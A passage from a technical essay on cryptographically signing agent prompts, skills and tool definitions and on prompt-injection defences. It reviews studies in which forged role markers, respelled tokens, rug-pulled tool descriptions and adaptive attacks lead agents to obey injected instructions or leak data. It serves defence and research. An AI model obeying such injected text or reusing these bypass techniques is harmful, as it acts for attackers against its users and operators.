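The agent must never hold a signing key that its own loader trusts. Keyfactor recommends keeping keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key, and using a central service to control who may sign which kind of instruction. For high-risk text, it suggests two signatures, such as the author's and a security reviewer's. The Update Framework's *Security*, which describes a design for safe software updates, also recommends requiring several signatures, so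 that an attacker would need more than one stolen key.

A second signature, from a reviewer, might have stopped the unapproved change to Grok's prompt if X's bot had refused any prompt without it. But if xAI's release system had automatically signed whatever reached it without review, the change would have gone out with a valid signature.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys altogether. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains how it works for an agent card:

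1. An automated build on GitHub proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority.
2. The authority issues a certificate that links a new key to that build process and expires within minutes.
3. The build signs the card, along with a record of the repository and code version that produced it.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The build discards the private key.

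Red Hat claims that this leaves "nothing to leak". That is true of the key, but anyone who can change the repository or its build process can now produce a valid signature. The program that checks the card must therefore check that the signer's identity matches the repository and build process it expects. Otherwise, it could accept a genuine Sigstore signature from another project as Harrow's.

The contractor can search the public log for signatures in the agency's name that nobody at the agency made. The log doesn't prevent such signatures, and somebody has to read it to find them.

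If a thief copies the contractor's private key, the contractor has to revoke it, which means getting every loader to reject it. Keyfactor advertises that loaders can verify signatures offline, but it also advises checking for revoked certificates, which takes either a network connection or a list delivered with the software. An offline loader will accept the thief's prompts until it receives a new list or the certificate expires. The thief can't extend the certificate's expiry date, because the certificate authority sets it, but can write a new expiry date in the manifest.

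Revocation can also invalidate genuine prompts that the contractor signed before the theft. If a separate service provides a trusted timestamp confirming that a signature existed by a certain time, the loader can keep accepting prompts signed before the theft and reject any signed later. The contractor should also use a different key for each client. Unmitigated Risk describes how companies couldn't block ConnectWise's certificate without also blocking legitimate software signed with it.

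### Old versions and mixed sets

A signature stays valid after the text goes out of date. Suppose version 6 of Harrow's rules listed Northgate Plumbing as an approved supplier, and Priya removed the company in version 7 after a dispute. Someone who can write to the folder could restore version 6 with its genuine signature.

To prevent this, the loader must store the highest version it has accepted, v_max, where the agent can't change it. It accepts a manifest with version v at time t only if v ≥ v_max and t is before the expiry date. If Priya resolves her dispute with Northgate, the contractor can restore the old text by signing it again as version 8.

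Metere's design includes such a rule. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signing MCP tool definitions, warns about an older version but leaves it to local policy whether to allow or block it. An operator who adopted that design would need to choose "block".

The Update Framework's documentation describes two more attacks. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides version 7 from the machine by continuing to serve version 6. The version check passes because 6 is still the highest number the machine has accepted, but the expiry check fails once the expiry date passes. In a fast-forward attack, an attacker who has the signing key signs a release with an enormous version number, so the loader rejects every genuine update as old. To recover, the owner has to replace the key and reset the loader's record of the highest version accepted.

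Keyfactor deals with old instructions by limiting the time between signing and use to a few seconds or minutes in interactive sessions, and up to several hours in batch jobs. This freshness window suits a one-off order, such as Keyfactor's example of transferring $1,728, which an attacker might otherwise repeat. It would be impractical for a system prompt that stays in use for months, because someone would have to keep re-signing it. A version number and an expiry date suit such a prompt better.

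The contractor also has to choose between signing each file and signing the whole set. If every file has its own signature, Priya can update SOUL.md without involving the contractor. But an attacker can then combine version 7 of the rules file with version 6 of SOUL.md, a pair that nobody approved together. If the contractor had moved the rule about new suppliers from the rules file into SOUL.md for version 7, the mixed prompt would lack that rule even though every signature was valid.

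Signing one manifest for the whole set prevents this. Priya could still sign SOUL.md as its author, and the contractor's manifest would specify which version belongs in the release. Every edit to SOUL.md would then need a new manifest.

A valid set can also end up in the wrong agent. Harrow's accountant might have a separate agent that is allowed to pay larger sums, and someone could copy that agent's signed prompt to the office agent. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, ties each signed list of skills or tools to one agent's identifier so that another agent can't reuse it. The "agent and model" entry in Harrow's manifest ties the signed set to one agent in the same way. The loader can check which model it requests, but not which model a remote provider runs.

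### Signing schemes now in use or on paper

Signing is more developed for model weights than for prompts. In April 2025, Google and its partners released the first stable version of a tool that signs models with Sigstore or ordinary keys. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's file format. The format lists the hash of every file in a model's folder, puts one signature on the list and stores the result as a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the format wraps the list and its signature in one envelope. The method doesn't depend on the files being weights, so it would also work for a folder of prompts.

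NVIDIA already signs agent skills this way. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers everything in a skill's folder, including the scripts, and a strict check fails if anyone has added a file. NVIDIA signs a skill only after scanning and reviewing it. Keyfactor recommends signing the text before analysing it, because otherwise somebody could change it between the two steps. NVIDIA deals with that risk by signing the exact folder it will publish. Harrow could review the prompt before signing it and scan it again on arrival.

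NVIDIA calls the signing a public experiment in its announcement of the scheme. The announcement's sample commands include an option to ignore unsigned files, although NVIDIA's documentation recommends the strict check for production. A user who copied the sample would not notice an extra file in the folder, which is a serious gap because an agent may read or run whatever it finds there.

Most skills have no such protection. The overview *skills registry threat models* (2026) reports that evidence of a skill's origin is mostly absent and that installation records typically contain a skill's name and version but not a hash of its contents. If a registry frees the name of a deleted skill, a stranger can publish different text under the same name and version. Because most loaders list every installed skill in the prompt, even one the user has forgotten, Harrow's manifest would also need to include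 the skills' descriptions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) still listed a signing protocol for skill registries as future work.

Tool descriptions are in a similar position. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no integrity check for tool definitions and that current clients don't alert users when one changes. A provider can therefore pass a review with a harmless description and later replace it with a harmful one, known as a rug pull.

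Bhatt and colleagues propose a defense against this trick. The provider signs each definition, and the agent's software checks the signature and stores a hash of the version that the user approved. If the definition changes, the software asks the user to approve it again. The signed definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface, the formal description of its inputs and outputs. But the paper's claim that this prevents rug pulls is too strong. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial information. The provider could make that change in the server's code without changing the definition or the interface.

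*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026) also proposes signed manifests for MCP tools and reports that verification succeeded 80% of the time on average. An operator would need to know what happened in the other 20%, because if genuine manifests sometimes fail, a loader that refuses to start the agent after a failed check will often block it when nothing has been tampered with.

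Tretyakov (2026), in *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents*, suggests a broader scheme in which any text for a model can come in a signed package. A checkpoint verifies the package against a list of trusted keys and applies the operator's policy before the text enters the model's input. This could cover documents from a known partner as well as the system prompt. But an ordinary sender, such as a plumber sending an invoice, is unlikely to sign documents this way, and even a signed document may have no authority to instruct the model.

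| Scheme | What the signature covers | When the check takes place | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyfactor, a commercial product | System prompts, launch instructions, approvals, tasks passed between agents | Before the agent starts, and at each update | The agent doesn't start, or doesn't get the instruction |
| Tretyakov, a published design | Any text sent to a model | Before the text enters the model's input | The operator's policy decides |
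| Red Hat, open-source software in development | Agent cards | When the system that manages the agents loads a card | The card never becomes active, but unsigned cards pass |
| NVIDIA, a public experiment | Whole skill folders | When the user runs the check | The user decides |
| Bhatt and colleagues, a proposal with a demonstration | MCP tool definitions | When the agent first meets a tool or an update | The software rejects, hides or flags the tool |
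| Metere, with open-source code | Skills and their manifests | At start-up | The skill doesn't load |

Red Hat's software has an audit mode that records failures without blocking anything, which is a sensible way to start. After the operator turns on enforcement, the software blocks a card with a bad signature but still accepts an unsigned one, so that teams can switch over gradually. An attacker who can replace a card can therefore get past the check by leaving out the signature. Harrow has a single agent and doesn't need a gradual switch, so its loader should treat a missing signature as a failure from the first day of enforcement.

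### What code signing never proved

Microsoft has had to make similar compromises. In 2013 it released a fix for a flaw that let attackers add malicious code to a signed Windows program without invalidating the signature. A strict check would have rejected some older legitimate software, so Microsoft made the fix optional, and in 2022 it confirmed that the fix would stay that way. Unmitigated Risk treats this as an early sign of the weakness that the ConnectWise attackers later used.

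Signing keys are another weak point. Since 2023, an industry rule has required publishers to keep their code-signing keys in certified hardware. Unmitigated Risk points out that a publisher can often satisfy the rule with a letter from an employee, and that attackers may not need the key. Atera, another maker of remote-support software, let anyone with an email address sign up for a free trial and download an installer that was linked to their account and signed by Atera's system. Attackers used this to get genuinely signed installers that gave them control of victims' computers.

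A prompt service could make the same mistake by letting customers fill in part of a prompt and then signing the result. Harrow's contractor could also make it by setting up a system that automatically signs any change the agent proposes.

Publishers can also sign malicious code themselves, knowingly or not. A maintainer of XZ, a widely used compression tool, signed releases that contained a hidden backdoor. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed malicious tool to test what it could do to an agent. The tool used an outside service to read text from scanned documents. It performed this task, but it also kept confidential items from earlier calls and secretly included them in its next request to that service.

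The signature was valid, and the service was on the list of permitted addresses. The researchers tested the tool under seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's system for restricting MCP tools, and it leaked the data in all 21 trials, three per configuration. With its kernel controls on, MCPGuard blocked a cruder tool that sent data straight to an unlisted server. Three trials per configuration are few, but the result isn't surprising, since MCPGuard controls where a tool may send data and isn't presented as tracking which data it sends. As a remedy, Aun and colleagues run each call in fresh copies of the tool that hold only the data their destinations may receive. They found no leak in 153 attack runs, but the protection comes from isolating the tool, not from the signature.

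A signed permission may also have no effect. A skill can list the tools it may use in an "allowed-tools" field. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code applies this list when it authorises tool use, but the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read the field. The same signed skill can therefore have more access in one program than in another.

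Keyfactor acknowledges that the same prompt may produce different results depending on the model and the context, but argues that this doesn't affect what a signature proves. That is correct for integrity and origin. Its explanation, that signing is concerned only with the instruction's intention, is wrong, because the loader compares bytes and would reject a rewording with exactly the same meaning. The variation does make the contractor's review of a prompt less reliable than his review of a program. He can expect a signed program he has tested to behave in much the same way next month, but a signed prompt can pass his tests and then behave differently because the provider has updated the model or a new email has arrived.

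### Which attacks the check stops

| Route of tampering | Does checking at load stop it? |
|---|---|
| An email, web page or document overrides the prompt | No. The stored files are intact, and the content arrives after the check. |
| The agent rewrites a signed identity file | Yes, at the next load. |
| A scheduled task keeps rewriting the file | Yes, but the agent stays offline until someone deletes the task or the loader uses a protected copy. |
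| The agent saves a false fact in its memory | No. The agent has to write there, so the file has no signature. |
| An employee edits the live prompt without access to the signing key | Yes, if the release system doesn't sign changes automatically. |
| An authorised signer approves a harmful change | No. |
| A thief signs a change with a stolen key | No, until the loader learns that the key is no longer valid. A second required signature would stop it. |
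| An outsider changes prompts in a database, as was possible with Lilli | Yes, if every server checks the prompt after reading it from the database. |
| A skill adds a new guidance file | Yes, if the loader refuses files that aren't in the manifest. |
| A shared rules file contains hidden instructions | Only if someone added them after the signing. Otherwise the signature covers them too. |
| A hook or plugin replaces text while the loader assembles the prompt | Only if the loader checks the text after the hook has run. |
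| Someone restores an old signed version | Yes, if the loader remembers the highest version it has accepted. |
| Someone puts instructions in a blank | Yes, if the manifest limits the values and the loader enforces the limits. |
| A tool maker changes the code behind an unchanged description | No. |
| Someone changes the loader or its trusted public key | No. The loader needs separate protection. |

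## Getting the model to respect signed text

Suppose Harrow's loader has checked every signature and built the prompt. The agent then opens an email from a stranger telling it to pay Northgate Plumbing. By then the loader has finished, so whether the agent pays depends on the model.

The analogy with code signing is weakest here. A processor never executes a program that the loader has rejected, but every token in a model's input, including those written by a stranger, can affect its output.

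### A signature is only text to the model

Leaving the signature in the prompt, next to the rules it covers, wouldn't help the contractor much. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which a model that predicts tokens can't do reliably. An attacker could also put an equally random-looking string in an email and claim it is a valid signature. The agent could call a program to do the arithmetic, but the model would still decide whether to call it and how to act on the result.

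An ordinary program therefore has to check the signature and pass the result to the model through some kind of mark, such as a label, a secret word or a special token. An attacker can then either counterfeit the mark or get the model to obey text that doesn't have it. Let f be the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model with a mark of authority, q the chance that the model obeys it in that case, and p the chance that the model obeys it without the mark. The attack success rate is then:

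f·q + (1 − f)·p

Good cryptography can bring f very close to zero, which leaves a rate of about p. For a signed program, p is zero, barring bugs, because a rejected file never runs. For a model, p depends on its training, the wording of the prompt and how hard the attacker tries. A developer who calls a scheme unforgeable is making a claim only about f.

### Secret words and secret tags

An early attempt used a secret vocabulary. Suo (2024), in *Signed-Prompt*, proposed the following steps:

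1. An encoder, itself a language model, replaces a sensitive verb in the authorised user's instruction with a string that hardly ever occurs in natural language. In Suo's test, "delete" became "toeowx".
2. A second model reads the encoded instruction together with any emails or documents.
3. If it finds "toeowx", it outputs the code for a real deletion. If it finds only the ordinary word "delete", it outputs an error code.
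4. An outside program carries out the deletion if it receives the right code.

Suo tested this with a prompted version of ChatGPT-4 and a fine-tuned version of a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither model produced the deletion code in response to an unsigned attack. The prompted model also handled every signed command correctly, while the fine-tuned one handled 73% of the multilingual commands, 87% of the direct commands and all the others.

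The secret word is more like a password than a digital signature, despite the scheme's name, and the model itself has to check it. The word also isn't tied to the rest of the sentence. If Harrow had a secret word for "pay", Priya's request would authorise a payment, but an email could still supply the wrong account number. Suo's attackers only gave plain commands to delete, in various languages and phrasings. None tried to make the model reveal the secret word or write the deletion code directly. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) similarly object that the developer of a scheme of this kind hadn't built or evaluated a full defence that accepts arbitrary prompts.

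Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, use secrets that change with every request. They generate them with HMAC, a standard way of computing a hash from a message and a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't predict them. The method has three steps:

1. The software generates five tags. One marks the user's instruction and another marks the outside text. The other three are for the model's output, where they mark its reasoning, the authorised response and any unauthorised response.
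2. The prompt tells the model to sort its answers into the right tags and gives it worked examples. The model may answer an instruction in an email, but it has to label that answer as unauthorised.
3. An ordinary program extracts the authorised response and discards the rest.

The researchers ran 100 test cases for each of three kinds of injected task. On GPT-3.5, five standard attacks succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases, and attacks tailored with full knowledge of the method never succeeded. On Llama 3 8B, the standard attacks succeeded in up to 10% of cases and the tailored ones in 26% to 34%. Without any defence, the tailored attacks on Llama succeeded in 60% to 98% of cases.

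In those failures on Llama, the tailored attack told the model to put its answer to the injected instruction in the authorised section, so nobody had to guess a secret tag. The program in the third step checks only which tag the model used. If the model complies with the attack, the program delivers that answer to the user.

The researchers also removed each half of the defence in turn on GPT-3.5. The tailored attacks succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases without the secret tags, and in 34% to 56% without the instructions about sorting answers. Both halves therefore helped, but the instructions, which rely on the model's compliance, helped more than the tags, which rely on cryptography.

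Wang and colleagues also tried what they describe as the worst-case attack, which used Llama's internal parameters to search for effective text. Its success rate was 70% without a defence and zero against FATH. But their hand-written attacks had reached 34% on the same model, so the search evidently didn't find the worst case. FATH also lowered the quality of ordinary answers. On a scale of 1 to 10, a GPT-3.5 judge's average score fell from 7.94 to 6.91 for GPT-3.5 and from 8.31 to 6.73 for Llama. Developers also have to write new defence prompts for each application.

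### Permissions and hashes inside the prompt

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) relies less on the model. The user's device adds a block listing the current permissions to each request. These permissions may depend on how recently the user entered a password. The model proposes actions, and the server checks each one against the block before carrying it out. In one of Chan's examples, text on a recipe website gets the model to try to email the user's password to a stranger. The server allowed the agent to read the website, but it blocks the email because sending it needs a higher permission.

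The cryptographic part, as Chan describes it, has a flaw. The block contains a public key, and the server uses the listed permissions to look up a private key and checks whether the two match. Public keys aren't secret, so an attacker who could alter the block might replace both the permissions and the key with another valid pair. A signature over the permissions and the particular request would prevent this.

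*Encrypted Prompt* gives worked examples but no experiments. Its main strength is that the server enforces the permissions, so the model doesn't have to respect them. Chan acknowledges that an injected instruction can still misuse any action the permissions allow, the same limit Ganesan acknowledged for signed mandates.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) also combines cryptographic checks with instructions to the model. It wraps each piece of text from a user or a tool in tags that contain a hash. A program checks the hash before the model reads the text, and can reject altered text. The prompt also includes directions for the model to treat outside content as untrusted and to refuse injected instructions.

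A secret key is essential, because otherwise anyone who changes the text can also compute a new hash. The hash also needs to be long. Those in the paper's examples have only eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. If those were the complete hashes and used no secret key, an ordinary computer could find a different text with the same hash in less than a day.

Even a perfect hash wouldn't make the text safe to obey. In the paper's example, the tags and hash surround a batch of 1,337 emails, one of which contains an injection. The hash would show that the batch hadn't changed since the tool returned it, but the injection was already in the batch. The model's instructions therefore have to keep it from obeying the injection, and in this example they aren't clear. They class the text in both the user's tags and the tool's tags as untrusted, so the model has to work out that it should still carry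 out the user's request.

Neelou and colleagues compare A2AS to HTTPS, which protects web traffic from being read or altered on its way. The comparison fits the hashes, since HTTPS doesn't guarantee that a website is honest either, but not the instructions, which they concede models may misinterpret or follow only partly. They claim that such instructions significantly reduce the success of attacks, but report no measurements of the framework.

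### Prompt Fencing

The scheme closest to code signing is in Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*. It divides the prompt into segments and attaches a description M to each segment's content C. The description gives the type of text, its source, the time and a trust rating: trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. The application computes the signature σ with a secret key SK:

σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces end to end. A gateway checks every segment before the model receives the prompt, and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. The model then reads the segments and their ratings. Current models have not been trained on this format, so Peh adds instructions telling them to obey only trusted segments and treat untrusted ones as data.

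The application also signs the untrusted segments. A valid signature on the stranger's email therefore shows only that the application rated this exact text as untrusted and that nobody has since changed the rating. If the application gave the email the wrong rating, the signature would still be valid.

In the main experiment, the model had to score restaurant reviews, half of which contained an injected instruction to output a score of 100. Peh ran 300 of these attacks without fences and 300 with them, divided equally between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without fences, 260 attacks (86.7%) succeeded, but none did with the fences and the added instructions. Creating and checking the signatures took about 2 milliseconds per request.

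The unfenced prompts lacked both the signatures and the instructions about trust, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of either. None of these 300 attacks tried to forge a fence, so the signature check was never tested, and plain labels with the same instructions might have worked just as well. In the formula, f was already zero for this experiment, and the instructions and labels lowered p from 86.7% to zero for one kind of attack.

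Peh tested forgery separately, with a single case. A review contained a marker that appeared to close the untrusted segment, followed by a fake trusted segment. The gateway rejected the prompt because the signature was invalid. At Harrow, one email like this could stop the agent from processing the morning's inbox, unless the loader first disabled any fence markers in the email. Disabling the markers would also prevent the forgery without a signature. Signatures would be more useful if a segment passed through several programs or companies before reaching the model.

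The prototype also fails to mark where the content ends when it joins C and M for signing, so two different pairs can produce the same string and therefore the same signature. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on how strictly the gateway reads the description, but including the length of each part in the signed string would remove the problem.

Peh calls the result a deterministic security boundary, which is true of the gateway but not of the model. Peh also acknowledges that the results depend on the model respecting the fences, and that enforcing the fences consistently would require models trained on them.

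| Scheme | What an attacker would have to fake | Who checks it | What still depends on the model | Attack success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | A secret word | The model | Acting only on the secret word | 0%, simple attacks only |
| FATH | Secret tags for each request | A program that reads the model's answer | Sorting each answer into the right tags | 0% on GPT-3.5 and 26% to 34% on Llama 3 8B, under tailored attacks |
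| Encrypted Prompt | A block of permissions | The server, before each action | Choosing well among permitted actions | Not tested |
| A2AS | A hash for each piece of text | A program, before the model reads the text | Following the added security instructions | Not tested |
| Prompt Fencing | A signed trust rating | A gateway, before the model reads the text | Obeying only trusted segments | 0 of 300, one kind of attack |

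### Reserved tokens

In all five schemes, the mark is made of ordinary characters, which the model reads like any other text. A reserved token could be a stronger mark because a well-built loader can keep outsiders from producing it.

In StruQ, Chen and colleagues compare prompt injection to a trick from the early days of payphones. The telephone network used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a control signal, and a caller found that a toy whistle could make the same tone and get free calls. The phone companies eventually fixed this by separating control signals from voices. StruQ tries to separate instructions from data in a similar way, by combining a filter with special training.

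The filter deletes any text that spells a reserved marker from outside data. It repeats this until the text stops changing, because removing one marker could join the characters on either side into another. The loader then uses the real reserved tokens to mark where the instruction and the data begin.

The researchers trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. They left half the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to any data the example contained, sometimes after a fake answer to the first instruction. The correct response always answered the real instruction and ignored the added one.

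They then tested whether injected text could make the models print a particular word:

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Successful entries from a public hacking contest | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Another language model writes and refines the attack | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
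| A search that uses the model's internal parameters | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

No handwritten attack in the study succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ, and the defence barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. But p differs greatly between the last two rows, even though the model and defence are the same. The filter still kept the reserved tokens out of outside data, and the attackers succeeded with other text that the model would obey.

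The last attack needs access to the model's parameters, which an attacker wouldn't have for most commercial models. The one above it works without that access, and Chen and colleagues found that its injections were often tailored to the task, for instance by presenting the attacker's word as a normal part of the requested answer. They had trained the models only on injections unrelated to the task.

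### The same text in different tokens

StruQ doesn't show how much of a marker's authority comes from the reserved token and how much from the way the marker is written. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) separates the two by varying how the server's software turns text into tokens. If a malicious email contains an imitation role marker, the software can encode it as one reserved token or as several ordinary tokens. The text and any log of it are identical in both cases.

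The researchers hid such markers in the results that a tool returned to the model. An attack succeeded if the model then called the attacker's tool. They compared three encodings:

1. **Reserved.** The markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
2. **Split.** The markers reach it as ordinary tokens, which makes the input slightly longer.
3. **Matched.** The markers stay reserved, but the software splits other words in the tool's result to give the input the same length as in the split version.

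The third version is a control. Without it, the extra tokens could have explained any difference. The researchers define the effect of the reserved tokens as:

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. In the notation used above, the matched version estimates q and the split version estimates p. These are the averages for attacks that tried to get the model to call a harmful tool, with 400 cases for each model:

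| Model | Matched | Split | Plain words instead of markers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 points |

For three of the four models, the reserved tokens accounted for most of the attack's effectiveness. An operator can therefore block many attacks just by encoding outside text as ordinary tokens. Results were similar for attacks that tried to steal data, except that Qwen3-8B showed no clear effect. The gap between reserved and ordinary tokens also appeared in a more realistic test, where the agent had to complete a task over several turns and the attack had to achieve its goal. The gap there was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

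Qwen3-8B was different because it usually recognised the marker from its spelling. Capitalising the marker's first letter reduced the split version's success rate by 39 points. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and suppressing this reasoning cut the split version's success rate from 75.3% to 35.8%. Extra reasoning can therefore help an attacker if the model uses it to work out what a fake marker is supposed to mean.

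The researchers also looked for what gives the reserved token its authority. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. On Llama-3.1, the researchers replaced the vectors of the reserved markers with those of the most similar ordinary tokens, and the attack succeeded in 98.4% of cases, essentially the same as before. When they instead used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that make up the marker's text, it succeeded in 58.4%. The authority evidently comes from a region of the vector space, and on this model, at least one ordinary token is close enough to that region to have the same effect.

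An attacker can't edit vectors through an email, but can look for ordinary text that produces similar ones. Zhan and colleagues tried this against a server that encoded every imitation marker as ordinary tokens. They first tried six ways of respelling the markers that they had fixed in advance, then searched 115 to 133 spellings per model:

| Model | No defence | Defence, best of six spellings | Defence, best spelling from the search |
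|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The defence looked effective against the fixed list but lost most of its effectiveness after a fairly small search over spellings. In three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was close to that of the reserved token.

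Many operators lack even the basic protection. Hugging Face's software has an option to encode special tokens in outside text as ordinary ones, but it works only for tokens the model's settings declare special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, the researchers found 67 different sets of tokenizer settings. In 33 of these sets (covering 255 models), the option missed the tokens that mark the start and end of tool calls and tool results. An attack using only those tokens gained 9.4 to 19.9 points from them on the models tested.

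If Harrow's contractor ran an open model, he could check this by putting the text of each role and tool marker in a test email and looking at the token numbers that reach the model. An ordinary log wouldn't reveal the problem because its text would be the same either way. If a provider ran the model, he would have to rely on the provider, because many services accept only text and convert it to tokens themselves. The study covers only models that the operator can host.

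### Training a model to rank its instructions

StruQ separates instructions from data. An agent needs finer distinctions, because Priya's requests should take priority over an email but shouldn't override the operator's rules. OpenAI researchers addressed this in 2024 with the instruction hierarchy, which Chen and colleagues describe as a generalisation of their approach. This method trains a model to rank the system message above the user's message, and both above tool output. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini, and the five ranked roles in the harmony format follow the same idea.

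The role markers get their meaning from this training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after general instruction training, and in each case the trained version gave more weight to reserved markers. That is desirable when the markers are genuine, but it also makes a successful forgery more useful to an attacker, so a better-trained model needs a more careful loader.

The evidence on how well the ranking withstands attack is less direct than some critics suggest. Peh cites a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues as proof that attackers can subvert learned hierarchies, and Chan makes a similar point with sources from 2019 and 2023. All of these sources were published before OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, so they don't test it. They do show that searches can find text that defeats other kinds of training, and the results for StruQ suggest that the same is true of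 the instruction hierarchy.

A model can also appear to have learned the ranking when it has learned something simpler. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 study described by Zhan and colleagues, found that fine-tuned models identify roles through shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close a passage is to the start of the input. The operator's rules usually do come first, so a model that relies on position would pass many tests, but it might fail when a long session or an unusual document changes the order. The study's remedy was to encode the boundaries between roles in the position numbers that the model receives with each token. Other researchers have tried separating instructions from data in the model's vectors. Both methods give the model a clearer signal, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

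The best way to test such training is to let the attacker respond to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) is about this kind of adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the text until something works. Zhan and colleagues cite it as evidence that recent defences frequently fall to such attacks, and based their own search on its approach. The difference between fixed and tailored attacks is also clear in the studies above:

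| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Attacks tailored to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATH | GPT-3.5 | 0% to 2% | 0% |
| FATH | Llama 3 8B | 0% to 10% | 26% to 34% |
| StruQ | Llama-7B | 0% to 1% | 58% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 0% to 2% | 56% |
| Encoding markers as ordinary tokens | GLM-4.5 | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Signed-Prompt | ChatGPT-4, ChatGLM-6B | 0% | Not tested |
| Prompt Fencing | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | One forged fence, which the gateway rejected |

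The rates aren't comparable across rows, because the studies used different tasks and definitions of success. Within each row, the tailored attacks usually succeeded much more often. FATH on GPT-3.5 is the exception, but its designers wrote the tailored attacks themselves, and an outsider with more time might have found a better one.

These experiments don't include a commercial model released in 2026, and newer models may well resist more attacks. But the *AutoRedClaw* attacks worked on OpenClaw agents running models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so recent models can still follow instructions in text they should treat only as information.

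### What the model would have to guarantee

For a signature to bind an agent's behaviour in the way that it binds a computer's choice of programs, unsigned text must never be able to widen what the agent may do. Let S be the signed text, U the request from an authorised user and E everything else in the input, such as emails and tool results. Let P(S, U) be the set of actions that the signed rules and the request permit, and A(S, U, E) the set of actions that the agent takes. The requirement is:

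A(S, U, E) ⊆ P(S, U) for every possible E

An email may still affect which permitted action the agent chooses. The agent has to take the £180 amount from the plumber's invoice to do its job. But no email could get the agent to pay a supplier who isn't on the approved list, however persuasive it was or whatever markers it imitated.

The hard part is "for every possible E", because experiments can only test a sample. If 300 independent attacks all fail, as in Peh's experiment, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that received one such email every working day might obey two or three a year. A real attacker can also search for attacks that work instead of sending typical ones, which is how the success rate against StruQ rose from almost nothing to more than half.

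None of these studies shows that a model can meet the requirement. The strongest results come from narrow tests with few or no tailored attacks, and nobody has offered a proof that covers every input. Signatures, reserved tokens and training can still make attacks considerably harder, so Harrow's contractor should use them, but he shouldn't rely on them to leave payments to the model's judgement.

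Even a model that met the requirement would need precise rules. Suppose the approved list contains only names, and an email gives false bank details for the plumber. The rules allow the agent to pay the plumber, so it could send £180 to a thief without breaking them. The contractor could prevent this by adding the approved account numbers to the signed list. An ordinary program could then check each payment against the list, regardless of the model's output.

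## Enforcing signed permissions where the agent acts

An enforcement point is a program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules. With one in place, the contractor doesn't need the model to be infallible. The model may still issue a call to pay Northgate Plumbing, but the enforcement point denies it because Northgate isn't on the approved list.

This arrangement can meet the requirement that no study has shown a model to meet by itself. Let M(S, U, E) be the set of actions the model asks for, given the signed text S, the user's request U and everything else in the input, E. If the enforcement point carries out only requests in the permitted set P(S, U), the agent's actions are:

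A(S, U, E) = M(S, U, E) ∩ P(S, U) ⊆ P(S, U)

This is true for every possible E, as long as every action has to pass through the enforcement point and no email can influence P. Somebody also has to write P in a form that a program can apply, which is the hard part.

### A prompt that carries its permissions

In February 2026, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, proposed signing an agent's permissions together with its instructions. They borrow the idea from fail-stop processors, in which a reliable checker surrounds unreliable hardware. Their "authenticated prompts" include the user's request and every instruction the agent derives from it. Each one is a signed record:

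P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The id identifies the record, and the parent field identifies the record it came from. The signature σ covers the hash of all the other fields. The policy lists the resources the agent may use (A), those it must not use (D), and limits such as read-only access or a maximum amount (C).

At Harrow Lettings, the design would work like this:

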